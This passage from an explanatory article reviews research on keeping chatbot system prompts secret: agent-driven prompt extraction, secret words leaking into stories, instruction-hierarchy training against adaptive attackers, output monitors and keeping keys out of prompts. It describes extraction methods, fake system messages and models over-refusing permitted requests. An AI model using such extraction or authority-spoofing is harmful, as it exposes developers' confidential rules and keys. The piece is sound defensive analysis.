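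OWASP also warns that attackers can work out many of a product's restrictions by using it and watching how it responds, so hiding the wording offers limited protection. This is good advice about access keys, permissions and spending limits, but it is less useful to a firm that mainly worries about copying, because that firm wants to protect the wording itself.

### Orders not to disclose

Many developers nevertheless rely on a sentence in the prompt that forbids disclosure. Zheng and colleagues tested this defence by using their JustAsk agent to attack four frontier models whose prompts were known. They also tested a more detailed defence, which described known framings so that the model could recognise them.

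The scores measure how similar the agent's recovered text is to the true prompt, so they don't give the proportion of the prompt that leaked. As in JustAsk's other tests, a stock answer could score well above zero.

To interpret the scores, a reader would need to know the floor, meaning the similarity that a model reaches without revealing anything. The effect of a defence would then be:

share of avoidable similarity removed = (score without defence − score with defence) / (score without defence − floor)

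Zheng and colleagues do not report a floor. The last two columns of the table show how much the conclusion would differ under two invented values for the floor.

| Defence | Average similarity | Share removed if the floor is 0.20 | Share removed if the floor is 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.719 | | |
| Order not to reveal the prompt | 0.676 | 8% | 25% |
| Description of known framings | 0.587 | 25% | 78% |

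The detailed defence could therefore have been fairly weak or quite strong. The researchers could settle this with a simple control, by comparing each model's answers with a prompt that the model had never received.

Which of the two defences works better is clearer than how much each one helps. Describing the framings lowered the average by 0.132, about three times as much as the plain order did. The plain order made the result slightly worse for one model, perhaps by chance or perhaps because it confirmed to the agent that there was something to find. A defence that lists framings may do little against a framing its author did not think of, and it makes every prompt longer.

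Secrecy orders look much less effective in these results than in the earlier test, where an order cut extraction from GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 to zero. That test used fixed, open requests, while JustAsk could change its approach after a refusal. A developer who tests a secrecy order by asking for the prompt a few times is running something like the earlier, easier test.

### Traces of a secret in a model's writing

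A model can also reveal something it was told not to disclose when no one has asked for its rules. In the main experiment of *Can You Keep a Secret?*, the researchers put one of 15 secret words in a model's system prompt, told the model not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. A guesser, usually the same model in a new conversation, then read two stories written with different secret words in the prompt and chose which one matched a given word.

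No story contained its secret word, but for five of the seven models, the guesser still chose correctly in 64 to 79% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. The clues were sometimes obvious. When the secret was "violin", one of Claude Sonnet 4.6's stories described a slender stringed instrument and a bow.

The order not to reveal the word helped most of the five models the team examined in detail. Without it, guesses were 97 to 100% correct for four of the five. The order lowered accuracy by 20 to 27 points for Llama 4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Sonnet 4.6.

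The researchers then gave the models a stronger order, which was to avoid any theme, image or wording associated with the secret. This pushed the guesser's accuracy well below 50% for every model but DeepSeek. With "patience" as its secret, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about a man who smashed a plate and drove off at high speed. GPT-5.4 followed the order so thoroughly that the avoidance became a clue. The guesser was right in only 8.8% of its trials, so always choosing the story the guesser rejected would have been right 91% of the time.

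Still, the stronger instruction helped when the guesser had no candidate words in mind. Given up to 20 attempts to name the word from a single story, the guesser succeeded for 45 of 210 stories under the ordinary instruction and 2 of 210 under the stronger one. Which instruction protects better therefore depends on what an outsider already suspects. A patron who only wants to know whether waivers exist is choosing between two possibilities, which is closer to the first test.

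Another instruction gave the model a second word, a decoy, to concentrate on. With Llama 4, correct guesses about the real secret fell from 79% to 51%, and the decoy became detectable in 71% of trials. The instruction worked only partly for DeepSeek and Opus and not at all for Sonnet. Moving the secret from the system prompt to the user's message increased leakage in all five models the researchers compared.

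These leaks depend on the model having free choices in what it writes. In five-paragraph essays, which have a more rigid structure, only Llama 4 leaked clearly. A library assistant that answers questions about opening hours makes few choices that a hidden rule could influence, so the risk is greater for a product that writes long reports. In the researchers' example, a financial assistant is told not to mention that its company is short of capital, and its report on an unrelated subject repeatedly uses phrases about running out of money.

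### Training models to protect their instructions

A developer who controls the model can train it to resist requests that conflict with its instructions. But a model that refused everything would also protect every secret. At OpenAI, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) designed the training tasks in *IH-Challenge* to discourage that shortcut.

Each task began with a simple, high-authority instruction, such as keeping a PIN secret, avoiding a word or answering in a set format. A second model, without safety training, then wrote a conflicting lower-authority message. It could test drafts on the model being trained and revise them based on what failed. A short program checked whether the final answer obeyed the original instruction, and the model being trained received a reward if it did. Because the attacking model practised against the latest version of that model, its messages became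 harder to resist as training went on.

In some tasks, the prompt contained a password and a statement that it was not confidential, while the user's message made a permitted request look forbidden. A model failed these tasks if it refused the request.

The team trained GPT-5 mini in this way and compared the result with the original. Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The tests closest to prompt secrecy improved by different amounts:

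- In Tensor Trust, a set of attacks from an online game about guarding secrets, success at resisting users rose from 86% to 94% when the protected instruction was in the system message.
- When it was in the developer message, success rose from 76% to 91%. This result matters more to outside firms, whose instructions usually arrive at that level.
- In a test where a tutor had to keep the answer to a maths problem from a student but could give hints, success rose from 96–97% to 99%.

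The trained model also did better against messages that contained a fake system message giving authority to the attacker. Its training had not included this strategy, so the result is some evidence that training can help against claimed roles as well as requests for passwords.

The team then recruited 127 people to attack the models and paid bonuses for success, usually from a pool of $510 per combination of model and task type. Participants, who could keep revising their messages, succeeded on 36.2% of tasks with the original model and 11.7% with the trained one, even though they made more attempts per task on the trained model (52 compared with 33). This is stronger evidence than a test using a fixed list of attacks, but the tasks included many instructions that had nothing to do with secrecy.

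The final model rarely refused to share information it was free to share. On tasks from the training family that tested this, the score rose from 79% to 100%. The model had trained on similar tasks, so the Tensor Trust version is a fairer test, and the score there barely changed, from 91% to 90%.

The comparison without the reversed tasks shows what they prevented:

| | All training tasks | Without the reversed tasks |
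|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 94.1% | 95.7% |
| Score when sharing was allowed | 95.0% | 83.1% |
| Helpfulness in safety tests | 77.3% | 61.3% |

Leaving them out raised protection by only 1.6 points but lowered helpfulness by 16, so the worse model would have scored higher in a study that counted only leaks.

Training also lowered the model's win rate against OpenAI's older o1 on ordinary chat answers from 71% to 66%, and a score for users' preferences from 0.46 to 0.40. Its results on science and mathematics tests hardly changed.

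The training also did not make the model secure against an attacker that kept learning. When Guo and colleagues froze the trained model and trained another model to attack it, the attacker's success rate started low and gradually rose. A deployed model is in much the same position between updates. The tasks also had to be simple enough for a program to grade, which suits PINs and banned words better than a rule that a model can restate in many ways.

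### Checking replies and leaving secrets out

Developers can also check each reply before the user sees it. The simplest check is a fixed program that searches for protected text. It would have blocked every disclosure that Zoppi Serpa and colleagues counted, since each contained the exact code. But a real attacker would have noticed the blocks and asked for the code in an altered form. The program would also have missed a French translation of the library's rule on waivers, because the translation contains none of the English sentence.

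A second language model can check the meaning instead. Guo and colleagues used one as a monitor, which read the whole conversation and rated how well the reply followed the instruction hierarchy. With the monitor, human attackers' success rate against the trained model fell from 11.7% to 7.1% of tasks (about 31 successes to 19). That difference could be due to chance, and the attackers also made fewer attempts per task on the monitored version. There is stronger evidence that the monitor slowed the automated attacker.

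Having a monitor read every conversation, including the harmless ones, adds expense and delay. If the monitor must see the complete reply, the product cannot show the text as the model writes it. The monitor can also block good answers. In tests with fixed attacks, extra safeguards of this kind often made the original GPT-5 mini more robust but slightly lowered its general performance. For the trained model, small gains in robustness came with larger losses in general performance, and some safeguards made both worse. A monitor therefore makes most sense for a weak model or for a product likely to face persistent attackers.

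Leaving the secret out of the prompt is the only one of these measures that doesn't depend on how the model behaves, because a chatbot cannot reveal an access key it never receives. The surrounding software can hold the key, check a customer's identity and enforce a spending limit, and pass the model only the result. The main drawback is the engineering work of building those checks and connecting them to the chatbot.

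Rules of conduct are harder to remove because the model needs them to do its job. If the library deleted every mention of waivers, the assistant might invent a policy when a patron asked about one. The library could instead tell the assistant to send all questions about reducing a charge to the staff desk. The staff's criteria would stay in a document that the assistant can't open, so a patron who extracted the instruction would learn only where to ask.
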